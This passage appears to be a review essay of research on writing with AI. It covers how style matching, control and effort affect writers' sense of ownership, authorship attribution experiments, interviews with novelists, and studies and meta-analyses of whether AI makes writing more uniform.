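Style matching clearly helped with the cover letter, but its effect on the proposal could be due to chance. A cover letter is about the person who signs it, so sounding like her may matter more. Style matching might help with fiction for the same reason, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

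The drops are harder to interpret than the benefit of style matching. Each kind of help had its own task, and nobody wrote a cover letter alone for comparison, so part of the 0.85 drop may reflect how people feel about cover letters rather than suggestions. The researchers assigned style matching at random within the same tasks, so the difference it made to the cover letters is good evidence of an effect.

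That effect may not come from the style, however. People who had supplied a sample knew it, and may have felt more ownership because they believed the suggestions were based on their writing. Draxler and colleagues had controlled for this belief by telling 30 people that GPT-3 had learned their personal style, but training it on the writing of only half of them. The texts for that half were measurably closer to their own writing, yet those people felt no more ownership than the others. With only 15 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

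### Whose name goes on the text

In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues ran an experiment on declared authorship with the same 30 people, who were asked to imagine visiting New York and produce four postcards to a friend. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a generated one, chose one from three generated texts, and accepted one generated text as it was. They then uploaded the postcards to a website with a blank field for the author's name.

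Participants mostly said that the generated postcards should belong to the AI. But for each kind of generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most of the others gave their own name. Changing up to 30 words made people feel more in control but didn't reliably make them feel more ownership. Seventeen of the 30 thought that labelling AI-written text should not be compulsory. Some called the AI just a tool, and one expected friends to be offended if they learned that the sender hadn't bothered to write.

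People might also be more careful with the byline of a short story than with the name at the bottom of a postcard. People sign a postcard to let a friend know who is thinking of her, and a person who signs a printed birthday card is not claiming to have written the verse.

In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 96 people, each of whom received two finished postcards. They told participants that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. Participants chose the author from a list that included their own name, "AI" and "Sasha". For the postcard attributed to the AI, 71 people (74%) credited the AI, and for the one attributed to Sasha, 79 people (82%) credited a human ghostwriter. The share who credited the AI was about three times as high as in the first study, probably because the list reminded people that they could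 name the AI, although the studies also differed in other ways. How often people hide a model's help therefore seems to depend a great deal on the form they fill in.

The evidence that people credit a human more readily than an AI is weaker than the published test suggests. Everyone judged both postcards, so the right test depends on how many people credited one ghostwriter but not the other. The published statistic, 31.92, is what the formula gives if those counts are replaced with the 71 people who credited the AI and the 17 who did not credit Sasha. The correct counts can't be worked out from the totals alone. Depending on what they are, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is anywhere from about 1% to nearly 30%.

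In US copyright law, authorship depends on whether a human determined the expressive content of the work, not on effort, bylines or feelings about the text. The US Copyright Office explained this test in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In the Office's view, prompts alone do not currently give people enough control over the output to count as its authors, however often they revise them. But people can hold copyright in their own writing where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of what the model produced. Someone who typed three nouns would own no copyright in the words of the resulting story, even if she loved it. Someone who wrote a detailed 160-word plot might own whatever the model kept of her prose, even if she disliked what the model did to the story.

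### Why ownership falls

People probably feel less ownership partly because they typed less of the text, which fits the modest correlation of 0.3 that Lee and colleagues found in CoAuthor. But people who wrote 161-word prompts scored 1.7 points lower than people who wrote the whole story, though they typed almost as much. Lehmann and colleagues' participants typed similar amounts with the list and with continuous text but rated their authorship differently. And people with style matching felt more ownership than those without it, even though they kept about five percentage points more of the model's text.

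Effort also fails to fully explain ownership, though it may help people feel that a text is theirs. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, ownership had a correlation of 0.67 with effort and 0.70 with the number of words written. These figures combine all four conditions, so they largely reflect the low scores of three-word prompts on every measure. In the second experiment, where every prompt was long, no correlation with ownership was above 0.42. The most useful comparison is between the longest prompts in the first experiment and writing alone. The differences in effort and time were small enough to be chance, but the difference in ownership was large. In *Who Owns the Text?*, writers found the assisted tasks less demanding than the email, but style matching raised ownership without making the work harder.

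Control fits more of the results. A person who writes a long prompt works hard but doesn't choose the final words, and a person who watches a phone write has to take back control after every unwanted phrase. Draxler and colleagues also found that people felt more ownership of texts they felt more control over, even after allowing for how they had produced each text. An extra 10 points of control on the slider went with about 2 extra points of ownership. But people rated control and ownership in the same questionnaire, and someone who dislikes AI may rate both low.

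In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) varied writers' control more directly. They compared two ways of getting AI help with revising a text: a chat window and an assistant that attached its comments to particular passages, as a human editor would. Writers felt more control and ownership with the attached comments and made more targeted revisions. They also found the work more mentally demanding, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of control and effort.

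People claimed slightly more ownership of a postcard when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought Sasha, a human ghostwriter, had (a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation). Control cannot explain this difference, because they had no say over either postcard and reported about the same level of control over both. Typing, effort and the actual source of the text were also the same. People may feel less ownership of a text when somebody else seems to have a claim to it, and they may think a human ghostwriter has a stronger claim than a program.

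Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher expects. Most of these experiments make that easy, because a person who writes a story alone, then gets one from a three-noun prompt, and answers the same ownership questions each time can guess what the researcher is comparing. This probably inflates some of the differences. It is a less convincing explanation for Joshi and Vogel's second experiment, because anyone trying to please the researchers would have given higher scores for longer prompts, and the scores did not rise. It also explains little of the effect of style matching, because each person was in only one of the two groups.

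One way around the problem is to look at what people do instead of what they say. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment with essays and stories in which people felt less ownership when a model was the main writer, but were still willing to give up some of their pay for its help. They may have felt the loss but decided the help was worth it. But they were writing for payment, and a writer working on her own novel might care much more about feeling that it is hers.

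## Interviews with writers about ownership and voice

When a writer rates her ownership of a story at 4 out of 7, the researcher learns how strongly she feels the story is hers, but not why. She may think of the plot as hers and the sentences as the model's, or the other way round, and an interviewer can ask her which. Interviewers have also talked to novelists and poets about work they care about, which the rating experiments mostly did not cover.

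### Ideas, sentences and effort

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 people who had each just spent 15 minutes writing with one of three programs. Nine were professional writers, mostly novelists, short story authors and poets, and nine had other occupations. In all three programs, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a paragraph to the end of the text on request, and only the presentation differed. "Wordsworth" was a chat window with a robot icon, "Autowrite" had menus and sliders for settings such as tone and creativity, and "Magic Quill" had one button with a sparkling quill on it.

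The title comes from a novelist's story about 1950s pancake mix. Buyers supposedly felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix didn't need. Carrera and colleagues wanted to know what people writing with AI had to contribute to feel they weren't cheating, and they heard three kinds of answer.

Some people felt they owned a story because the ideas were theirs (conceptual ownership). An animation researcher argued that a book belongs to its writer even if an editor works on it, because the writer contributes the ideas. Others needed the language to be theirs (stylistic ownership). The novelist with the pancake story found the generated text so unlike his own that he couldn't claim ownership of the result. Some needed to have put effort into the writing (effort-based ownership), like the poet who wanted to be able to say that he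 had "sweated it out".

People also meant different things by control. Some felt in control because they could press buttons and change settings, others because they could steer the model through what they had already written. Others felt in control as long as they could work in their usual way, for example by deleting sentences they disliked. The novelist with the pancake story writes partly to let his subconscious surprise him, and long chunks of generated text spoiled that, even though he could delete every word.

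The sliders in Autowrite were fake, but one participant said that being able to adjust the settings made her more confident about the text. Another noticed that they didn't seem to do anything. People can feel more in control of a model without having more control over it, so they may rate their control highly only because a program looks adjustable.

Professional writers tended to care most about style, and non-professionals about ideas. Carrera and colleagues also conclude that the chat window led people to value ideas more, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the four people they quote in support, one had used Autowrite, according to their own list of participants, and two of the other three were non-professionals, who might have stressed ideas anyway. A novelist who used the chat window said the opposite, that she no longer felt like the author because the program had put its own language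 into her text. Only three professionals and three non-professionals used each program, so a real effect of the chat window would be very hard to detect.

### What makes writing authentic

Hwang and colleagues asked 19 professional writers, hired through Upwork, what makes writing authentic. Each then wrote two passages of about 200 words in the CoAuthor editor with GPT-4. The model had a sample of the writer's own work to imitate in only one of the two sessions.

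The researchers coded six of the 19 writers as saying that authenticity depended partly on who produced the text, and eight as saying that the text had to sound like its writer. Sixteen said authenticity depended on the writer's own experience, feelings or identity being in the work. An Asian American romance writer said that a model could assemble a story about the Asian American experience from online sources, but doubted that it would have "the true authenticity behind it". On this view, a suggested sentence could match a writer's style perfectly and still be inauthentic.

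Even so, most of the writers considered co-written work authentic if they had contributed more to it than the model, and they didn't measure contribution by word count. One called the real contribution "content gatekeeping", which means deciding what goes into the text. By this standard, someone who rejects four suggestions and accepts the fifth unchanged has made a real contribution, even though the model wrote the whole sentence. The standard is generous, since almost anyone who reads the suggestions before accepting them will meet it. In Carrera and colleagues' interviews, a short story author proposed nearly the opposite, judging by how many of the model's words stay in the text unmodified.

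Most writers found help least threatening in the middle of the process, after they had a rough vision of the piece but before they had worked out the ideas. They thought they would be more likely to follow the suggestions if they had no vision yet. Many didn't want generated text, but wanted help with research beforehand or feedback afterwards.

Most of the writers preferred the version that imitated them. Many also believed they had contributed much more when using the other version, because they had to revise its suggestions more often. The logs show no reliable difference in how often they asked for suggestions or how many they accepted. The writers may still be right, because acceptance rates don't measure how heavily someone rewrote a sentence after accepting it. But their estimates of who did how much need checking against a record.

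### What readers noticed

Hwang and colleagues then recruited 30 keen readers on Reddit to read work by six of the writers. Each read the sample that one writer had submitted at the start and that writer's two co-written passages.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Written alone | Co-written, model imitates writer | Co-written, no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.71 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Creativity | 3.76 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
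| Likely to be by a human alone | 3.73 | 3.00 | 3.09 |

The differences in enjoyment and creativity could be due to chance, but the difference in the last row is reliable, so the paper's summary, that readers could not distinguish AI-assisted work, is too strong. Readers couldn't identify which parts of a passage came from the model, but on average, their judgments of whole passages leaned in the right direction. They may have been responding to polish, though. The writers had chosen the unassisted samples to represent their work and had only 20 to 25 minutes for each co-written passage.

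After learning which passage the writer had written alone, readers rated how well the other two preserved the writer's authentic voice. The average ratings were 3.30 with imitation and 3.37 without, slightly above "moderate". These readers knew the writer's voice only from one short passage. Someone who had read six of a novelist's books could judge much better whether the seventh sounded like her.

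### Owning a story that sounds like someone else

In *TombWriter*, five experienced writers spent three days working on their own stories with a program built by Andersson and Elmqvist (2026). The writer enters a premise, invents characters with traits and goals, and describes the start of a scene. The model then proposes what happens next, one short action at a time. In the paper's example, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, are fighting over the last carton of milk, and the model proposes that Bob, who is taciturn, lets go and slinks off. The writer can accept this, reject it, edit it or ask for a bolder version, in which Bob twists the carton out of Alice's hands. The model turns the events into prose only after they are settled.

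All five writers said the finished story was theirs. One said it would not exist without him, and another said she had supplied the creative input. But several also said it didn't sound like them. "Your voice/style is lost almost entirely," one said, though the story was "still yours" because the premise and characters were. Another felt in control until the last step, when the program produced the prose, and was reluctant to claim the story because it was so obviously AI-written. So losing one's voice can also weaken the sense of ownership, at least when other people might notice.

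The program almost guarantees this split, since the writer controls the events and the model writes the sentences. Five people are also too few to show how common it is. The writers may have meant more than wording by "voice". The man who said his story would not exist without him also said he had lost his voice, because the characters didn't speak or act as they did in his head. That is partly a complaint about characterisation, whereas Matsuda's definition of voice concerns features of language and presentation.

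A writer can also feel less ownership of AI text that matches their voice. A self-published novelist interviewed for *From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2024) said that the AI imitated the novelist's style so well that 30% to 35% of the work could be credited to the AI. The novelist felt less ownership partly because of this close match.

A single ownership question would not distinguish owning a story's plot from owning its voice. Suppose Dora plots a story in detail and a model writes it in bland prose, while Emil lets a model invent the plot and write it in a perfect imitation of his style. Both might rate their ownership 4 out of 7, Dora because the prose isn't hers and Emil because the plot isn't his. If the designers then improve the imitation, Dora's rating might rise while Emil's stays the same. The average would rise a little, and the designers might conclude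 that imitation helps everybody slightly.

None of the four questions that Joshi and Vogel used asks whether the text sounds like the writer, so they don't measure voice separately from ownership. Andersson and Elmqvist call for separate measures of the two. Researchers could start by having writers rate "This story is mine" and "This story sounds like me" separately, and by asking a reader who knows each writer's work whether the story sounds like that writer.

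Separate ratings might also help explain why style matching raised writers' sense of ownership in *Who Owns the Text?* but imitation lowered it for the novelist. People writing cover letters may mainly have been relieved to lose the stock phrases, while a novelist who can no longer tell which sentences are his may start to doubt all of them. One novelist's remark is not enough to confirm this explanation.

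### Novelists and poets who choose their own tools

Between late 2023 and mid-2024, Guo and colleagues interviewed 18 fiction writers, poets and essayists who already used AI. They also watched most of the writers work on a current project for about half an hour with their usual programs. Six writers used AI only for things like research and feedback and did all the writing themselves. Four had it generate text that they refined sentence by sentence, and five had it generate whole scenes or chapters.

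One self-published novelist said of a story premise, "The words—AI wrote them, but I feel ownership of the idea." The same novelist later had AI devise the main plot of a book in an unfamiliar genre to speed up the work. The feeling of ownership faded, and the novelist used less AI in the next project. The unfamiliar genre may have contributed, but the change fits the idea that this writer's sense of ownership depended on devising the plot.

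An essayist in the same study treated ChatGPT like a human companion and would not use any of its lines, because there was no proper way to give it credit. Another participant compared himself to a film director and the AI to an actor, and was happy to keep its text. Both cared about ownership, but they thought of the AI differently and so made different decisions about using its text.

Writers don't always want to keep to their own voice. One novelist, who had written three books without giving the main character a hair colour, used AI to write the rich descriptions that didn't come naturally. A poet liked the model's mistakes because the odd phrases gave them new ideas.

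Professional writers also disagree about whether ownership depends mostly on the sentences. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a literary novelist tied ownership to "how sentences are sculpted" and refused to delegate that, while a hobbyist fantasy writer used AI for prompts and background settings. That fits Carrera and colleagues' contrast between professionals and others. But in Guo and colleagues' study, the novelist who felt ownership of the idea while AI wrote the words also lives partly on writing income. So do three other writers in the study, all of whom have AI generate whole scenes or chapters. The difference may be between literary fiction, where readers pay attention to style, and genre fiction, where publishing quickly brings in more money.

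### Writers who refuse

Guo and colleagues left out people who don't use AI, a group that may include most novelists. Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. A third used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. But 87% were "extremely negative" about AI writing even short sections of a novel, which is close to suggesting sentences, and 43% felt that way about using it to edit.

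These figures don't isolate concern about voice. Of the same novelists, 59% said they knew that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment, and 85% expected AI to reduce their income. Someone angry about either might reject a suggested sentence even if it was good.

Writers give several reasons for refusing to use AI that would still apply if a model could imitate them perfectly. The novelist Stephen May worried that AI would take the necessary "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft and make the finished book worse. A screenwriter quoted in NYU Tandon's *Rivalry as a Craft* said they would be "miserable inside" if AI did the work. A participant in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) said that a story with AI contributions is no longer "writing" but more of a game or an experiment. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a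 writer felt that competition from AI obliged them to put the energy into writing something without it.

Other interviewers found writers more open to AI. *Holding the Line* (Behrooz, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of its 37 writers, who ranged from amateurs to professionals, were interested in some AI assistance, though some needed firm boundaries. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which develops language models, and they were partly asking under what conditions writers would accept AI. The answers also depend on what the interviewer means by assistance, since the same novelist might welcome help with research but reject a suggested sentence.

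### Volunteers and short trials

How researchers recruit participants affects the opinions they hear. Carrera and colleagues recruited partly through the first author's literary friends, Guo and colleagues recruited partly through online forums about AI, and Andersson and Elmqvist recruited only people who had already used AI writing tools. The novelists in the Cambridge survey mostly gave opinions about uses of AI they had not tried, so some might think better or worse of those uses after trying them.

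Counting how many interviewees said something is also risky. Only five of Carrera and colleagues' 18 participants mentioned steering the model through their own text, although all of them could do so. The other 13 may have done it without thinking of it as control, or the subject may not have come up.

Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar program is also a poor guide to how someone will feel about a novel written over a year. Guo and colleagues' participants had used AI for months or years, but they knew they were being observed, and a few said they worked more hurriedly or self-consciously than usual. Andersson and Elmqvist describe an earlier study that followed professional playwrights for seven months. The playwrights used AI throughout and maintained that the creative effort was "uniquely their own", yet most eventually decided that the technology wasn't suitable for writing plays.

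## Published writing since ChatGPT, and analyses that pool many studies

People in the experiments wrote for a researcher, usually in one sitting and with one model. Outside the lab, people choose their own tools, and many use none. If AI also makes everyday writing more alike, the stories people post and publish should have become less varied since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts in seven collections, from Reddit stories to speeches in the US Congress. The researchers tracked some of these collections over time. To answer a separate question, they also had models rewrite texts that people had written.

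### Reddit stories before and after ChatGPT

The researchers compared writing over time using 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people reply to prompts with stories, along with local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The stories date from January 2018 to November 2024, and each has at least 200 words.

Sourati and colleagues measured the complexity of each text using five features. Four describe vocabulary, including the share of different words and the number of words used only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each feature across texts, then averaged the five variances. A low average means that the month's stories were about equally complex. Two very different stories could have identical complexity scores, so the measure can't show whether plots became more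 alike.

The variance among stories rose by an estimated 0.42 when ChatGPT came out, apparently in standard deviations of the monthly values, though the rise could be due to chance. It then fell steadily by 0.0021 per unit of time. Sourati and colleagues say they counted time in months, which would make the fall only 0.05 over two years, too little to cancel the initial rise. But their margins of error are consistent with each other only if the unit is days. In that case, the variance fell by about 1.5, leaving it roughly 1.1 standard deviations below its earlier trend by late 2024. They describe their results overall as a sharp drop at ChatGPT's launch followed by further decline, but only the variance among news articles dropped sharply at launch.

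They also tested whether the share of AI-written stories in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. They estimated this share with Binoculars, a detector that flags text unusually predictable to a language model. The share helped predict the variance (p = 0.002), but the test is fragile. It used the previous 20 months of both series, which required estimating 41 numbers from 62 months of data. ChatGPT did not exist in 38 of the 62 months, so most of the detector's flags from that period were probably false alarms. The same test found no reliable link for news articles.

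### What a trend can't show

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, states that language models "are making writing styles more similar". The Reddit trend is compatible with that, but it can't show who used a model. Binoculars gives a monthly share of AI-written texts and works best on texts that a model wrote almost entirely. It would probably classify a text as human-written if the writer accepted three suggested sentences and typed the rest.

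The forum may also have changed because writers left or joined, moderators removed different posts, or readers rewarded different prompts. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) shows how much a forum's membership can change, though it covers political discussion groups, not stories. In r/AskConservatives, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments, and their comments were slightly more alike than those of established members. Among people who commented both before and after ChatGPT's release, comments did not become more typical of their group, and in most of the groups they became slightly less typical. A forum's writing can therefore become more uniform without any individual writing differently.

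The same paper withdraws an earlier finding that some of these groups had converged after ChatGPT, because the apparent change came from text length. Length could affect the story trend too, since vocabulary scores would become more uniform if stories became more uniform in length. Sourati and colleagues describe no adjustment for length in their measure.

Following the same people over time solves part of the problem. Doshi and Li (2025) did this in *Writing in Symbiosis* with 2,100 users of the chat service Discord, whose messages are very different from fiction. They measured how much easier each text was to predict for a recent model than for one trained only on text from before 2022. By mid-2023 this gap had grown by 23% in the Discord messages and by 15% in a separate collection of computer science papers. It then shrank from its peak by 18% and 12%. Multiplying the changes (1.23 ×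 0.82 and 1.15 × 0.88) puts both about 1% above their starting levels.

Doshi and Li suggest that people began to avoid phrases that sounded like AI. People may also have tried ChatGPT and lost interest, or newer assistants may have stopped using the phrases that made older ones easy to recognise. The researchers sorted the Discord users into "Adopters" (18%), whose style moved towards recent AI text, "Resistors" (21%), whose style didn't, and "Pragmatists" (41%), who wrote more about AI but mostly kept their style. The rest fitted no group. These labels imply motives, but the researchers didn't ask users about their motives, and some "Resistors" may simply have kept writing as they always had.

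*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) divides researchers into those who adopted GPT and those who didn't. The adopters' abstracts moved towards the style of GPT-revised text, and the others' did not. That is what one would expect if GPT caused the change. But researchers usually have to infer adoption from the writing itself, so the abstracts of those classed as adopters will resemble GPT's style partly by definition.

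In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT. They hypothesized that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. If that also holds for stories, a measure of vocabulary could miss the more important change.

### Models rewriting human stories

In their other test, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 of the Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite each one, so the writers, prompts and plots were the same in both versions. The table shows how much the variance in complexity fell, calculated from the variances they report.

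| | Asked to rephrase | Asked for the best syntax and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 16% (could be chance) | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 24% |

The paper summarises its rewriting results as a 21% to 50% reduction in variance. The results for stories mostly fit this range, but those for research abstracts were less consistent. When Llama 3 improved the syntax of the abstracts, their variance rose by 23%.

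This is good evidence that these models make writing style more uniform when they rewrite whole stories. It is weaker evidence about co-writing, because no writer saw the new versions or restored a favourite sentence, and a suggested sentence doesn't change the rest of the text. The effect also depends on the prompt. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI revision of 6,875 student essays made some structural features more uniform, but a different prompt to the same model made them more varied.

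The rewrites changed how the texts were written but mostly kept their meaning. Across all the collections, 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. Embedding scores tend to be high anyway, but four members of the team also compared 20 pairs of stories and judged nearly all of them very similar.

Sourati and colleagues also tested something close to voice, using essays, speeches and social media posts instead of stories. They trained classifiers to guess facts about an author from the original texts, then applied them to versions rewritten by models. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For the speakers' age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. The classifiers also tended to mistake rewritten texts for the work of older people, men and Democrats.

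The rewrites may still contain traces of the authors' traits that the classifier missed. A classifier trained on original texts will do worse on any unfamiliar kind of text, and one trained on the rewrites might learn to recognise those traits again. But a reader who knows someone's old writing is in much the same position as the first classifier, and may also find the new version harder to recognise as theirs.

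### Machine text in published novels

Novels on sale give more direct evidence of how far AI text has spread. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The detector found no AI text in 63% of the novels, up to a quarter AI text in 17%, and more than a quarter in 20%. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so, as in the postcard experiments, readers could not tell from the byline.

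A novel in the 20% group might come from someone who accepted many suggestions or from someone who typed a premise and published the result. The figures also depend on the detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, and warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced.

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly studied sales, not how similar the novels were to one another. But they also counted rare expressions that occur in existing books, defined as phrases found in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among top-selling novels, those with a lot of AI text contained more of these expressions than those with none. This measures similarity to older books, and two AI-assisted novels could each share expressions with different older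 novels and still be quite unlike each other.

The range of books on sale could also narrow because some people publish more. Of 385 bylines that kept releasing books with a lot of AI text after their first such book, 287 published more per month than before, and the busiest reached dozens of books a year. If those books resemble one another, readers will have less variety, even if AI doesn't change how other authors write.

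### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. For similarity, a common scale is

*d* = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation

which makes it possible to compare an experiment that scores stories by embeddings with one in which people judge how varied the ideas are.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pools 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Its statistical model allows for the tendency of estimates from the same study to agree. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of *d* = 0.334 toward greater similarity. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece made with AI has a higher similarity score than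 about 63% of unassisted pieces. The AI plot ideas in Doshi and Hauser's study had a somewhat larger effect, about half a standard deviation.

De Rooij and Biskjaer divided the tasks into four kinds: open-ended exercises (such as listing uses for a paperclip), idea generation for a defined problem (such as improving public transport), writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for idea generation. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports no strong evidence of differences among the other three. The best guess for writing is therefore a small effect, perhaps below the overall average. This guess is rough because the 19 studies average fewer than five per kind of task.

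In the pooled studies, the more constrained tasks showed the larger effect, which counts a little against the idea that stories have more to lose than essays because a topic constrains them less. De Rooij and Biskjaer explain the pattern by saying that people lean more on a model's predictable suggestions when a problem calls for a specific solution. A story prompt is more constrained than listing uses for a paperclip and less constrained than a transport problem, and a writer stuck for a way to end a scene may also have a fairly specific problem.

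They also argue that an effect too small to notice in one text could matter once very many people use similar models. That is reasonable as a point about what readers will come across. But most of the pooled experiments already compare a group in which everybody could use AI with one in which nobody could. Wider use would bring ordinary writing closer to the first group, but the effect would exceed what the experiments measured only if writers also began to imitate one another's AI-assisted work.

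### Why another analysis found a much larger effect

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found a much larger loss of diversity (Hedges' *g* = −0.86). Hedges' *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples. The sign is negative because they measured diversity, not similarity.

The diversity result comes from only four of the 28 studies, with six estimates and 1,017 people. In a meta-analysis of this kind, each estimate gets the weight

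weight = 1 / (*v* + *τ*²)

where *v* is the uncertainty of that estimate and *τ*² is how much the true effect varies between estimates. Here *τ*² was large (0.31), so it swamped the differences in *v*, and all six estimates got 16% to 17% of the weight. One of them comes from a study with 59 participants, which therefore counted about as much as studies several times its size.

That study may not belong in the average. It evaluates short stories written by people and by 60 models. Holzner and colleagues list it under comparisons of people with AI, but not under comparisons of assisted with unassisted creativity. It probably shows the variety of stories written by models, not of stories co-written with them.

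Removing the most extreme of the six estimates reduces the effect to −0.66. The original result is also uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.33 to −0.40, and the small end is close to de Rooij and Biskjaer's 0.334. Their analysis also covers more kinds of task and includes newer studies, since Holzner and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025.

The choice of standard deviation may explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose AI raises the average similarity between stories from 0.50 to 0.52. If similarity varies across pairs of stories with a standard deviation of 0.10, *d* is 0.2. If the researcher first averages each writer's similarity to everybody else, those averages might have a standard deviation of only 0.04, and the same rise gives a *d* of 0.5. Studies of homogenisation use both methods, so equal values of *d* don't always mean equal changes in the texts.

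Holzner and colleagues had more evidence on creativity, with 21 estimates from 12 studies. People with AI scored higher than people without it (*g* = 0.27), but nearly all the gain came from tasks other than writing. The estimate was 0.74 for product ideas and 0.05 for creative writing, where the plausible range ran from −0.41 to 0.51. That range easily includes the modest gains in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but also a loss. As in that experiment, the gain in ratings can't be weighed directly against the loss of diversity.

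### After the AI is taken away

De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled a subset of studies that gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and found that some of the similarity remained. They call this evidence preliminary because the subset is small. If the effect lasts, carry-over is a problem for experiments in which each person writes both with and without a model.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long experiment that randomly assigned 61 students to work with or without ChatGPT. Every day, each student listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a product design problem. The tasks did not include story writing. On days 2 to 6, one group had ChatGPT running GPT-4. On days 1 and 7, both groups did the same pair of tasks without it. On day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The table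 shows the average embedding similarity of the uses they listed.

| | Day 1 | Days 2–6 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Had ChatGPT on days 2–6 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The students with ChatGPT also produced more novel and useful ideas while they had it, but most of that advantage was gone by day 7. The extra similarity fell from 0.13 to 0.03 on day 7 and was 0.06 on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that the homogenising effect outlasts the creative benefit.

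The rise between day 7 and day 30 is odd, because a habit picked up from ChatGPT should fade over three weeks rather than double. The day-30 task was part of a follow-up survey. If the students completed it unsupervised, those who had spent a week learning to use ChatGPT for such tasks may have been more likely to open it again. A change of object may also explain some of the difference, since one group might happen to think of similar uses for a sponge.

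Another measure in the same paper gives a different result for day 7. Liu and colleagues mapped the embeddings of the uses in two dimensions and measured the area that each group's answers covered. The areas were identical on day 7, at 0.22, and the former ChatGPT users covered less only on day 30 (0.15 against 0.23). The significance tests also need caution, because the similarity scores come from overlapping pairs of ideas by only about 30 people in each group.

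Studies of ordinary writing haven't found a lasting change either. The established Reddit commenters wrote no more alike after ChatGPT's release than before, and the average style of Doshi and Li's texts had almost returned to its starting point by 2024. But neither the comments nor the texts were fiction, and nobody knows how many of the writers had used a model.

A test with stories would be fairly simple. Writers could write stories for several weeks, some with sentence suggestions and some without, then all write one more in a supervised room with no AI. If the former users' stories were more alike than the other writers', and this was still true of stories written a month later, the suggestions would have changed the writers as well as their texts.
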